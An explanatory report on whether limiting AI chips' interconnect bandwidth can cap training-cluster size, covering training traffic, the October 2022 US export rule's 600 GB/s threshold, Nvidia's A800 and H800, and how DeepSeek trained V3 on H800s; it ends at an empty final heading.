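# Limiting communication between AI chips to cap the size of training clusters

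## Why large-scale training depends on links between chips

Developers train large AI models on clusters of thousands of processors that work on one model at the same time and exchange data throughout. These processors, called accelerators or AI chips, are built for the arithmetic of AI and include Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. To keep someone from training very large models, a government can restrict the chips themselves or the links between them. Restricting the links means limiting interconnect bandwidth, the amount of data per second that a chip can exchange with other chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists physical limits on chip-to-chip networking as one way to enforce a cap on computing power. The US export rule of October 2022 contained such a limit, and the rule of October 2023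 dropped it.

Restricting the links between chips is appealing because it could make them poor components for a giant training cluster while leaving them good for ordinary work, including running finished models. Whether it would do this depends on what the chips send one another and how often.

### Why one chip is not enough

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. In each training step, a chip runs a batch of text forward through the layers, measures how far the model's predictions were from the real text, and works backward to compute the gradient, which holds one correction for every parameter. The chip applies the corrections and starts on the next batch.

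Training a model on a single chip would take years, even if the model were small by present standards. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on training traffic, estimates the time for a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A chip that processes 10,000 tokens a second would need 100 million seconds, or more than three years.

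A single chip also has too little memory to train a large model. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 GB at two bytes per parameter, and training needs four to ten times that, because the gradients and other working data must also be stored. Nvidia's current Rubin chip has 288 GB, so three to seven of them could hold such a model during training. Training time, far more than memory, is why developers use thousands of chips. This matters for any cap, because a group of chips can be big enough to hold a model but much too small to train it in a reasonable time.

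### What the chips send one another

Developers divide the work in several ways, and each produces its own kind of traffic.

Under data parallelism, every chip (or group of chips) holds a complete copy of the model and works on a different part of the batch. The copies must combine their gradients before updating their parameters, so that they all apply the same correction. This synchronisation happens once per training step, but the gradient is as large as the model. In an example from Avesani and colleagues, eight chips train a copy of GPT-2, an early model with about 128 million parameters, and synchronise a 256 MB gradient at each step.

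Pipeline parallelism splits a model's layers into consecutive stages. For example, eight chips might each hold 12 layers of a 96-layer model. The first chip sends its activations, the intermediate results from its last layer, to the second chip, and so on through the stages. The corresponding gradients then travel back in the opposite direction, so each chip sends data only to its neighbours. In the GPT-2 example, about 50 MB crosses each boundary in each direction per portion of text. This volume is modest, but the next stage sits idle if the data arrives late.

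Tensor parallelism splits each layer's matrix multiplications across several chips, which must add up their partial results before the calculation can continue. A standard implementation needs this sum four times per layer in every training step, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. In the example, that means combining 50 MB every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward pass.

Tensor parallelism needs much faster links than gradient synchronisation. When eight chips combine data in the usual way, each sends 1.75 times the size of the data, so tensor parallelism would need about 59 GB/s out of every chip to keep up with the forward pass. In the same example, gradient synchronisation sends 448 MB per chip about every 0.6 seconds, or about 0.7 GB/s. Both figures are for a tiny model on a mid-range chip and rise with faster hardware, but in general tensor parallelism still needs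 the fastest links. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that tensor parallelism becomes 10 to 30 times slower if eight chips have to exchange partial results over a server's ordinary connections, at 32 to 64 GB/s.

Large training runs combine these methods according to how the chips are connected. Tensor parallelism stays among chips with the fastest links, while pipeline stages and copies of the model spread over the slower network. *NIXT* (2026), a paper on a monitoring tool, recorded the traffic in a run of Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 2,048 chips. The run used tensor parallelism over eight chips and eight pipeline stages, so each copy of the model occupied 64 chips and the cluster held 32 copies. Of the bytes recorded, 70.4% went only through network cards, over the slower network, and 29.6% went only over the fast links. A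 rule aimed only at the fast links would therefore not have restricted most of the traffic, although the traffic on those links was presumably more urgent.

Developers can also choose how to divide the work among chips. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a configuration without tensor parallelism, because 16 pipeline stages provided enough memory. The developers added expert parallelism, in which the model contains many specialised sub-networks on different chips and sends each token to a few of them. They kept this to groups of eight chips because larger groups did not bring proportional gains, mainly due to the network. A developer with slow links will first rearrange the work, and the links will limit what can be trained only if that fails.

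### The layers of a cluster

The wiring has a steep hierarchy. Closest to the processor is the chip's own memory. Next come the scale-up links, such as Nvidia's NVLink, which join the chips within a server or rack. The scale-out network, usually InfiniBand or Ethernet, joins servers or racks into a cluster. Beyond it are the links between data centres. NVIDIA gives these figures for a Rubin chip in its 72-chip rack:

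| Layer | What it connects | Rate per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | the processor and its own 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s |
| Scale-up links (NVLink) | the 72 chips of a rack | 3 TB/s |
| Scale-out network | racks within a data centre | 0.45 TB/s |
| Links between sites | data centres | no rating per chip |

Each step outward within the data centre cuts the speed by a factor of six or seven. Older descriptions of Rubin have higher numbers because Nvidia lowered the memory figure from 22 TB/s and the NVLink figure from 3.6 TB/s in September 2026, without an announcement, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. Speeds are still rising steeply over the long term. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* puts NVLink at 600 GB/s per chip for the A100 of 2020, 900 for the H100 of 2022 and 1,800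 for the B200 of 2024. The A100's figure was also the threshold in the US rule of October 2022.

All the chips at a site share the network lines to other sites, so a chip's data sheet doesn't list them. But *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers have a strong interest in joining several smaller clusters in different places for one training run.

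Two conventions make such figures easy to misread. Chip specifications usually use bytes (GB/s) and network specifications use bits (Gb/s), with 1 GB/s equal to 8 Gb/s. Chip specifications also tend to add up both directions of a link, while network ratings normally cover one. For example, WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, a republished Nvidia text, rates Rubin's network cards at 1.6 Tb/s per chip. This is 1,600 Gb/s, or 200 GB/s in one direction and 400 GB/s in both directions combined. The table's figure of 0.45 TB/s (450 GB/s) is slightly higher because Nvidia raised the rating by an eighth in the same September revision. A legal threshold has to specify both the unit and whether it counts one direction or both. Otherwise, people could disagree about the limit by a factor of two, eight or sixteen.

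### Why answering requests needs less outside traffic

A trained model can also be too big for one chip. According to *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference* (2025), the chips that share a copy then pass activations and stored intermediate results to one another, much as they do in training. If those chips all belong to one pod, a group of chips that communicate with one another at full speed, hardly anything except the text of the answer has to leave the pod. Running the model produces no gradients to share, and no other pod's work depends on the results.

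During training, pods that hold copies of the same model must repeatedly combine gradients as large as the model, which takes far more bandwidth than sending out the tokens of an answer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes giving each pod enough outside bandwidth for those tokens but too little for gradients. This assumes that a whole copy of the model fits in one pod.

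### Three quantities that a rule can limit

"Limiting interconnect" can mean three different things:

1. the speed of one chip's links;
2. the number of chips it may communicate with at full speed;
3. the speed allowed outside that group.

It is tempting to think that a limit on the speed of a chip's links also limits the size of a cluster. A small calculation shows otherwise. Suppose that *p* chips each hold a copy of a model with 10 billion parameters, whose gradient *M* takes up 20 GB. They synchronise in a ring: each chip cuts its gradient into *p* pieces, and the pieces travel round the ring twice, once to be added up and once to distribute the totals. On each trip a chip sends *p* − 1 pieces of size *M*/*p*. In total it sends

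2 × (*p* − 1)/*p* × *M*,

which approaches 2*M* and never exceeds it, however many chips there are.

| Chips in the ring | Data each chip sends | Time at 100 GB/s one way | Time at 50 GB/s one way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 35 GB | 0.35 s | 0.70 s |
| 1,000 | 40 GB | 0.40 s | 0.80 s |
| 100,000 | 40 GB | 0.40 s | 0.80 s |

Halving the speed of the links doubles the time for a synchronisation, whether the cluster has a thousand chips or a hundred thousand. If the chips compute for 10 seconds between synchronisations, the slower links make each step about 4% longer, which the owner can tolerate.

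The calculation favours large clusters in two ways. First, it leaves out the fixed delay of each hand-over, which would add up in a ring of 100,000 chips. In practice, engineers would arrange the chips in a tree or nested groups, where the number of successive rounds grows much more slowly. Second, it assumes that each chip keeps the same amount of work as the cluster grows. If the developer uses ten times as many chips without enlarging the batch, each chip computes for only one second between synchronisations, and halving the link speed then makes a step nearly 30% longer. Slow links can therefore reduce the number of chips worth connecting, but they do not set a maximum.

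Limiting the size of the pod doesn't cap the size of a training cluster by itself either. NVLink already connects a Rubin chip only to the others in its 72-chip rack, yet NVIDIA offers a design for a data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips, because the racks have a good network between them. Limiting the speed of connections outside the pod also has little effect if the owner can make the pod as large as they like. To cap the size of a useful training cluster, a rule must both fix the size of the pod and keep its connections to everything else slow. O'Gara and colleagues discuss one design that does this and another that sets an adjustable cap on the number of linked chips or on the total bandwidth between them.

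### Firmware, keys and the root of trust

A manufacturer can restrict link speed by leaving out some of the circuits. But a chip that communicates fast with some chips and slowly with others has to establish what is at the other end of the link, which involves three pieces of security engineering.

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its parts, including its links. Anyone who can replace the firmware can probably remove a limit it contains. Cryptographic keys come in pairs. A chip signs a message with its private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this chip signed it and that nobody has altered it since. Chips can use these signatures to identify one another, and a regulator could sign an instruction that changes a limit. The hardware root of trust is a protected part of the chip that holds its secret keys and checks that its firmware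 is unaltered.

Nvidia's chips already have much of this. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis, describes an identity key that Nvidia fuses into each GPU, start-up code that nobody can change afterwards, and signed reports on the firmware the chip is running. The newer Blackwell generation can also encrypt the NVLink traffic between chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). But Nvidia developed these functions for customers who rent computers and do not want the operator to read their data. A cap on cluster size has to hold against the chip's owner, who has physical access to the machine and unlimited time, and O'Gara and colleagues judge that the physical security of existing devices is not designed for such an opponent.

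## The October 2022 US rule and its 600 GB/s threshold

On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell its A100 chip, or the forthcoming H100, to China or Russia. The requirement also covered any future chip whose peak performance and chip-to-chip speed both reached roughly the A100's level, according to the company filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China*. SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that Nvidia's rival AMD had also received notice of the restrictions, and put the Nvidia sales to China at risk in that quarter at $400 million.

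Six weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), or BIS, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export controls, turned the comparison with the A100 into numerical thresholds. BIS announced its rule on 7 October and published it on 13 October, and the entry for AI chips, numbered 3A090, took effect on 21 October. The entry covered chips that had both links of at least 600 GB/s and a processing speed score of at least 4,800. Exporters needed a licence to send these chips to China, and BIS would presume against granting one.

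### What counts towards the 600 GB/s

The link condition applied to chips that had, or could be programmed to have, an "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate over all inputs and outputs" of 600 GB/s or more. The rate counted only traffic to or from integrated circuits "other than volatile memories".

This wording specifies bytes, not bits, and counts both directions together, so a chip that sends 300 GB/s while receiving 300 GB/s is exactly at the threshold. The exporter also has to add up every connection, so a manufacturer could not avoid the entry by dividing the same bandwidth among more and slower ports. An A100 has 12 NVLink connections of 50 GB/s each, which makes 600 GB/s. Its PCI Express connection, the standard link to a server's main processor and network cards, provides another 64 GB/s. On a plain reading this counts too, for a total of 664 GB/s.

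Volatile memory, such as the memory next to the processor in an AI chip, loses its contents when the power goes off. The 80 GB version of the A100 exchanges about 2,000 GB/s with this memory, and the better gaming cards of 2022 also had memory speeds above 600 GB/s. BIS gave no reason in the entry for excluding volatile memory, but the reason is fairly obvious. Memory speed determines how fast a chip can work alone, so a threshold that included it would have been a poor measure of how well the chip works with others.

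BIS used the highest transfer rate that the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, so nobody had to measure it. But the entry gave no formula for adding up the rates of separate connections. One commenter asked for a definition and an explanation of the calculation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) responded by referring to rewritten technical notes, whose main change concerned processing speed.

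### Classifying the A100 and H100

To calculate the processing score, an exporter multiplied the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it worked on. A chip reached the threshold of 4,800 with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. AI chips typically do twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long, so both formats give about the same score. If the scores differed, the highest counted. The entry covered both analogue and digital circuits and added their scores together, so a designer could not get under the threshold by splitting the work between the two.

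The A100's score follows from its design. The specifications in *NVIDIA Hopper GPU Architecture and H100 Accelerator Announced* include 432 tensor cores, the units that do matrix arithmetic, and a top clock speed of 1.41 GHz. Each core can do 256 multiplications and 256 additions of 16-bit numbers per clock cycle. This gives

432 × 512 × 1.41 billion ≈ 312 trillion operations per second,

which is also Nvidia's official figure. Multiplied by 16, it gives a score of 4,992, only 4% above the threshold.

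The H100 has 528 tensor cores, each twice as fast per cycle. At Nvidia's provisional clock speed of 1.78 GHz, the same calculation gives about 962 trillion operations per second. Nvidia's final figure for the server version was 989 trillion. Nvidia also advertised 1,979 trillion for sparse matrices, in which the chip can skip some of the zeros, but BIS counted only the speed for dense matrices.

The table adds the older V100 for comparison and leaves out PCI Express, which does not change any of the results.

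| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | Score (threshold 4,800) | NVLink speed (threshold 600 GB/s) | Under 3A090? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 trillion | 2,000 | 300 GB/s | no |
| A100 | 312 trillion | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | yes |
| H100 | 989 trillion | 15,824 | 900 GB/s | yes |

The A100 sits so close to both thresholds that BIS almost certainly derived them from it, as the August letter also suggests.

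The scoring had a flaw that makes no difference to these three chips. BIS defined an operation's bit length as that of its longest input or output. Tensor cores often multiply 16-bit numbers and add the products into a 32-bit total, so a literal reader could multiply by 32 instead of 16 and give the A100 a score of 9,984. The example of 300 trillion operations at 16 bits suggests that BIS did not intend this. Another commenter complained that BIS had not defined "operations". BIS conceded in 2023 that the calculation was ambiguous and replaced it with a measure called total processing performance.

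### Why a chip had to meet both conditions

A threshold for processing speed alone would have covered some gaming cards. Nvidia's RTX 4090, which went on sale in October 2022, can do about 330 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 5,280, higher than the A100's. But the entry did not cover the card, because it has no NVLink and communicates with other chips only over PCI Express, at 64 GB/s.

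A threshold for links alone would have covered the chips inside network switches, which move huge amounts of data but do little arithmetic. When a commenter asked about switches and routers whose components met the thresholds, BIS replied that it had not intended the controls to cover telecommunications equipment.

Requiring both was a deliberate choice, because in a lower tier of the same rule BIS made either of two thresholds enough. That tier, entry 3A991.p, covered chips with a processing speed of 8 trillion operations per second or a transfer rate of 150 GB/s, according to summaries by the law firm Covington and the export control office of Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory. It came under anti-terrorism controls, which required licences for countries such as Iran, Syria and North Korea, so sellers could generally still send these chips to China.

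A manufacturer that wanted to keep selling to China therefore had two ways to keep a chip outside 3A090. It could reduce the chip's processing speed, which buyers pay for, or slow its links. For the H100, the first option meant cutting processing speed by more than two-thirds, while the second meant cutting NVLink speed by a little over a third (somewhat more if PCI Express counts). Nvidia slowed the links and sold the modified chips as the A800 and H800.

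### What "programmable to have" implies

Suppose a manufacturer ships an A100 with firmware that limits its NVLink connections to 400 GB/s, and different firmware would restore the full 600 GB/s. The entry still covers this chip because somebody can program it to have the controlled transfer rate. To take the chip out of the entry, the manufacturer has to make the reduction permanent, for example by leaving some of the links unconnected or by blowing fuses inside the chip that nobody can restore.

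The rule is harder to apply to a chip that accepts only firmware signed with the manufacturer's private key. The manufacturer can restore the chip's full speed, but the buyer cannot. The plain wording also covers this chip, because BIS did not write "programmable by the user". That seems sensible for an export control, since somebody could steal the key, or the manufacturer could sign faster firmware after the chip has left the country.

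The manufacturer could object that BIS took the transfer rate from the brochure, which gives 400 GB/s. This argument would be risky, because it gives the words "programmable to have" very little effect. They would still matter for field-programmable chips, which BIS listed among its examples and whose circuits the buyer configures after purchase. Such a chip has no fixed transfer rate until someone configures it, and one commenter asked BIS for guidance on this problem. BIS may have had mainly these chips in mind, but it did not restrict the clause to them.

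Under the clause, therefore, a limit that someone can lift later does not help a manufacturer stay below the threshold. The same would apply to the adjustable caps that researchers have since proposed, which an authorised body could raise after sale. Even with perfect cryptography, a chip with such a cap would be rated at the highest speed the cap could allow.

### The reasons BIS gave, and what the link condition was for

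BIS justified the rule on grounds of national security and human rights. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, to build autonomous military systems, to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and to monitor its citizens. At a public briefing, the assistant secretary for export administration said that the United States now wanted to keep as large a lead as possible in key technologies, where it had previously been content with a relative advantage (Kendler, 2022, *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*). She also said that BIS had drawn the measures narrowly to limit their effect on commerce. When someone asked how BIS defined AI, she replied that the controls depended on the chip's technical parameters, not on any definition of AI.

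All of these are reasons for restricting advanced chips in general. Kendler described the link condition only as covering chips "capable of very rapidly sending information to other chips" and did not explain why that ability mattered, so the condition's purpose has to be inferred.

The threshold was plausibly meant to make large clusters harder to build, since BIS restricted supercomputers in the same rule. It may also have been meant to separate data-centre chips from gaming cards, in keeping with the promise of narrow measures.

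BIS may well have wanted both to separate products and to impede large clusters, but the threshold was much better at the first. The A100's links were about ten times as fast as the RTX 4090's, so almost any threshold in between would have separated them. The 600 GB/s limit was a weak obstacle to large clusters, because a buyer would hardly notice the difference between a thousand chips at 590 GB/s and a thousand at 600. Even halving the link speed can have little effect, as in the ring calculation in the previous section.

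### What the rule left free

BIS confirmed in 2023 that 3A090 and 4A090, the matching entry for computers that contain such chips, depended on the performance of a single chip, so the size of the order made no difference. Under 3A090, a laboratory in China needed a licence to get one A100 for a workstation, but a company did not need one to get 10,000 chips with the same processing speed and 590 GB/s links.

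A rule on interconnect can limit three quantities: the speed of one chip's links, the number of chips that can communicate at full speed, and the speed of the network between servers. BIS's entry limited only the first, so the buyer of those 10,000 chips could join them into a single training cluster with InfiniBand or Ethernet.

A separate part of the rule covered whole systems. Sellers needed a licence for chips and various other items that they knew were for a supercomputer in China. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical maximum of at least 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations per second) at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. That volume is roughly a room 20 metres square with a 3-metre ceiling. The A100 can do 19.5 trillion operations per second at 64 bits, so about 5,100 chips with the same arithmetic speed would reach the 64-bit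 limit, whatever the speed of their links.

This came closer to a cap on cluster size than anything in 3A090, but it fitted AI training badly. Developers train mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so a chip designed purely for AI can have little capacity for 64-bit or 32-bit arithmetic and add little to the total. An owner could also avoid the definition by spreading the same machines over a larger space. The definition contained no minimum link speed. BIS later explained that its note about "closely coupled" processor cores described a typical supercomputer, with thousands of cores in one place on a fast network, and added no further requirement. Computers joined over long distances through the internet fell outside the definition.

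Enforcement depended on what the seller knew. One commenter pointed out that a Chinese operator could buy a system below the limit and quietly enlarge it later with parts from someone else. BIS answered that it would keep adding organisations involved with supercomputers to its Entity List, which imposes extra licence requirements on those listed. It said sellers should assess the information they receive in the normal course of business, but it did not expect them to obtain a statement from every computer user in China.

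Another commenter noted that Chinese customers could rent computing power in other countries without any chip entering China. BIS shared the concern and said in 2023 that it was still considering how to regulate such rentals.

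## Nvidia's A800 and H800, built below the threshold

In November 2022 Nvidia confirmed that it was selling the A800, an A100 with slower links, in China. In March 2023 it confirmed the H800, an H100 modified in the same way. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were already using the H800, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*.

Nvidia may have designed the A800 before it saw the final rule. It told Reuters that production had begun in the third quarter of 2022, according to The Express Tribune. If that means the calendar quarter, production began before BIS announced the rule on 7 October. But Nvidia could already tell from the letter of 26 August that slower links would be enough to avoid the licence requirement.

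### What Nvidia changed

The table compares the four chips in the versions that mount directly on a server board. Link speeds count both directions together, as BIS did. The last column divides computing speed by NVLink speed, which gives the number of operations a chip can do in the time it takes to exchange one byte.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | Memory bandwidth | NVLink speed | Operations per byte exchanged |
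|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 trillion | 2,039 GB/s | 600 GB/s | 520 |
| A800 | 312 trillion | 2,039 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 780 |
| H100 | 989 trillion | 3,350 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 1,100 |
| H800 | about 988 trillion | probably 3,350 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 2,470 |

The A100's figures come from NVIDIA's data sheet. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* lists the same computing speed and memory bandwidth for the A800, and NVIDIA's data sheet for a workstation version also gives the 400 GB/s figure. The H100's memory bandwidth comes from a specification list by Source Code, a server reseller.

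Nvidia did not publish the H800's details at first. A Chinese industry source quoted in Asia Financial's *Nvidia Tweaks Another Flagship AI Chip for Export to China* said its link speed was about half the H100's, which Tom's Hardware took to mean 300 GB/s. LBCI's *China's AI industry barely slowed by US chip export rules* (2023) reports that Reuters later saw a specification sheet listing 400 GB/s. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that trained its models on H800s, gives the same figure.

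*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's paper on hardware, reports that each H800 did 432 trillion operations per second, or 43.73% of its 16-bit peak. This puts the peak at 988 trillion, which matches the H100's within rounding. The only reductions the paper mentions are in NVLink and 64-bit arithmetic, so the H800's memory was presumably as fast as the H100's.

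Nvidia drastically cut the H800's 64-bit speed. AFOX's *TESLA H800*, a vendor's page for the plug-in card, lists 0.8 trillion 64-bit operations per second, while the H100 on a server board can do 67 trillion. Entry 3A090 did not require this cut, so Nvidia probably made it because of BIS's separate definition of a supercomputer. About 1,500 H100s reach that definition's 64-bit limit of 100 petaflops, but it would take 125,000 of the H800 cards. About 3,900 H800 cards would still reach the definition's 32-bit limit. The cut had almost no effect on AI developers, who rarely use 64-bit arithmetic.

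Even with PCI Express included, the A800 had a total of 464 GB/s and the H800 528 GB/s, both below the 600 GB/s threshold. Nvidia could have kept one more 50 GB/s NVLink connection on either chip and still stayed under it. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* raised the possibility that the company was leaving room for a 500 GB/s successor.

### Whether a buyer could restore the speed

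BIS's entry also covered chips that could be programmed to reach the threshold, so Nvidia needed a permanent limit. Its spokesperson told Reuters that the A800 met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". Nvidia attributed this to the A800's hardware in AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*, which suggests a physical change to the chip rather than just a firmware setting. Nvidia did not describe the change in either statement. Silicon UK's *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls* reports that the company declined to say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department about the chip.

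DeepSeek's experience is weak evidence that the H800's limit on NVLink speed worked. Its engineers wrote low-level code to get more out of the chip and would have liked faster NVLink, but Zhao and colleagues report an achievable speed of about 160 GB/s in one direction, below the rated 200 GB/s. A company that had removed the limit might not have reported it, though.

### What people expected in 2023

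In May 2023 Naveen Rao, chief executive of MosaicML, a startup that helped customers run AI models on limited hardware, estimated to Reuters that the slower links would make the whole system 10 to 30% slower. He said there were ways around the limit "algorithmically". The report, which LBCI carried, includes no model or cluster size for his estimate.

An anonymous industry source considered a worse case, in which training takes twice as long and so costs $20 million instead of $10 million. The source thought Alibaba or Baidu could easily pay that. Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research in Shanghai, said the AI companies he spoke to considered the handicap "relatively small and manageable".

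Cade Daniel, an engineer at the software company Anyscale, said that the restriction would have had more impact if models were still getting bigger, as the industry had expected two years earlier. The slowdown depends on the model and on how the developer divides it among chips, because both affect the amount of traffic between them.

Tencent had cut the training time of its Hunyuan model from 50 days to 11 in 2022 and projected 4 days on its new H800 cluster, according to Jiemian's *Tencent launches new HCC*. The 11 days were on Tencent's previous cluster, so the comparison doesn't show how long the same number of H100s would have taken.

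Tencent had also improved the network between servers. Lv (2023), in *Tencent Debuts Pepped-Up Computing Cluster to Help With AI Push*, gives its bandwidth as 3.2 terabytes, but this almost certainly means 3.2 terabits per second, the combined speed of eight 400 Gb/s network cards. Tencent claimed that the network raised GPU utilization by 40% and reduced training costs by 30 to 60%, according to TechNode (2023). Tencent was describing its own product, but its claims show that a buyer of H800s could try to compensate for their reduced chip-to-chip bandwidth by improving the network between servers.

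Nvidia told Reuters that the rule required "an expanding gap between the two markets", and its chief scientist, Bill Dally, expected training requirements to keep doubling every six to twelve months. The specifications support the claim of a growing gap. The A800 lost a third of the A100's NVLink speed, the H800 lost 56% of the H100's, and a version of the 2024 B200 with 400 GB/s links would have lost 78%. But Nvidia had an interest in telling regulators that the gap was large, and slower links do not necessarily slow training by the same proportion.

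### DeepSeek-V3 and its cluster

DeepSeek trained its DeepSeek-V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, because it sends each token to only a few of its expert subnetworks. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the main training run covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days. Later stages brought the total to 2.788 million GPU-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, this comes to $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

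Each server held eight H800s joined by NVLink, and each chip had its own 400 Gb/s InfiniBand card. In each direction, a chip could transfer up to 200 GB/s over NVLink and 50 GB/s over InfiniBand, a ratio of four to one. For an H100 with the same card, the ratio is nine to one.

Zhao and colleagues write that the eight InfiniBand cards compensated for the slower NVLink. However, Nvidia's own H100 servers also came with eight. DeepSeek therefore had the same network between servers as a typical H100 owner, but slower connections within each server.

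DeepSeek used switches with 64 ports in two layers, a design that can connect 16,384 GPUs, but its cluster had just over two thousand. Zhao and colleagues attribute the smaller number to "policy and regulatory constraints". They do not name the constraints, but by the time of the training run the October 2023 rule had ended legal sales of the H800 to China. The supply of chips, rather than their slower links, seems to have limited the cluster's size.

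### Doing without tensor parallelism

In training, DeepSeek did not use tensor parallelism, the method that depends most on fast links.

A rough calculation shows the likely cost on H800s. Suppose that eight chips share a standard layer of width *h*, which means that a list of *h* numbers represents each token. Such a layer has about 12*h*² parameters, and training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Each chip does an eighth of this work:

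6 × 12*h*² / 8 = 9*h*² operations.

At two bytes per number, each of the layer's four sums of partial results combines 2*h* bytes, and every chip sends 1.75 times that amount:

4 × 1.75 × 2*h* = 14*h* bytes.

The times below are for one token in one layer. They assume that the H800 and H100 both compute at 500 trillion operations per second, about half their peak, and that both reach 80% of their rated NVLink speed, as DeepSeek's H800s did. That is 160 GB/s in one direction for the H800 and 360 GB/s for the H100.

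| Layer width | Computing | Sending, H800 | Sending, H100 | Extra time on H800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 1.21 µs | 0.72 µs | 0.32 µs | 26% |
| 16,384 | 4.83 µs | 1.43 µs | 0.64 µs | 15% |

Both results fall within Rao's range of 10 to 30%. The wider layer loses less because computation grows with the square of the width, while traffic grows only in proportion to it. A developer who sends data while the chips are computing would lose less in both cases.

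DeepSeek avoided this overhead by dividing the model in other ways. It used 16 pipeline stages and spread each layer's experts across 64 chips. To fit the model into memory, the chips discarded some intermediate results and recalculated them when needed. This took a little extra computing, and the engineers had to write a more complicated program.

A developer with H100s might also have chosen to train without tensor parallelism. In its 2024 technical report, DeepSeek called the method "costly" and explained that it had saved enough memory to do without it. DeepSeek attributed the decision to the H800's limited NVLink only in the 2025 paper.

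### Sending tokens to fewer servers

In DeepSeek-V3, most of the traffic comes from the experts. Almost every layer has 256 experts spread over 64 chips in eight servers, plus one that every token uses. Each token also goes to eight of the 256. If those eight are in eight different servers, a chip may have to send the token over InfiniBand eight times.

DeepSeek therefore allows each token to go to at most four servers. The source chip sends the token once to each server, and the receiving chip there forwards it over NVLink to the chips with the chosen experts. This halves the worst-case InfiniBand traffic.

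The drawback is that the model has fewer experts to choose from. For each token, it ranks the servers by the scores of their best experts and picks only from the top four, so it may miss a high-scoring expert on another server. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek tested how such techniques affect accuracy, mostly with smaller models. The only result they report, an accuracy loss of less than 0.25%, is for 8-bit arithmetic, not this routing rule.

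InfiniBand was the bottleneck. A token in 8-bit form takes up about 7 KB. Sending it to four servers over InfiniBand at 50 GB/s takes 0.57 microseconds, and passing it on to eight chips over NVLink at 160 GB/s takes 0.36. The two transfers happen at the same time, so the exchange takes as long as the slower one. On an H100, the NVLink transfer would take only 0.16 microseconds, but the whole exchange would still take 0.57.

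DeepSeek's engineers reached a similar conclusion. They calculated that each token could have used up to 13 experts instead of 8 with the same communication overhead, so NVLink had spare capacity in this exchange even after the reduction. On these figures, NVLink would have become the bottleneck only if its achieved speed in one direction fell below 100 GB/s, which corresponds to a rating of about 250 GB/s by BIS's counting method. The routing rule mainly reduces the load on the InfiniBand network, so an H100 owner with the same network would have had just as much reason to use it, although Zhao and colleagues present it as an adaptation to the H800.

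### Communicating while computing

Even with these savings, communication took about as long as computing. Doing one after the other would have left the chips waiting about half the time, so DeepSeek developed a scheduling method called DualPipe to do both at once.

Under DualPipe, a chip handles two small portions of the batch together, one moving forward through the layers and the other moving back. While the chip computes for one portion, it exchanges data for the other. DualPipe feeds portions into the pipeline from both ends so that every chip has work in both directions. This requires the cluster to hold two copies of the model's parameters, which DeepSeek had enough memory for because it had spread the experts over so many chips.

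The schedule hides communication only if the communication takes no longer than the computation. The two took about the same time, so DeepSeek had little margin. A slower InfiniBand network would soon have left the chips waiting for data, but NVLink could have been somewhat slower without delaying the traffic between experts.

Hidden communication still takes up part of the chip. An H800 has 132 streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that contain its arithmetic units, and DeepSeek set aside 20 of them, or 15%, to handle communication. These 20 moved data between InfiniBand and NVLink, added up results from the experts and converted number formats, while their tensor cores sat idle. DeepSeek also used custom low-level instructions to keep this traffic from interfering with the other 112.

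The slower NVLink accounts for at most part of the 15%, because an H100 would also have needed some of its multiprocessors to forward data between the two networks. It might have needed fewer with its faster NVLink, but DeepSeek had no H100 cluster to compare with.

DeepSeek also reduced the amount of data the chips exchanged. They sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers, which halved the outgoing traffic, but returned the results in 16 bits to preserve accuracy. The engineers developed a more precise 8-bit format as well, but abandoned it because encoding and decoding could have added 50 to 100% overhead to the exchange.

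### Running the finished model

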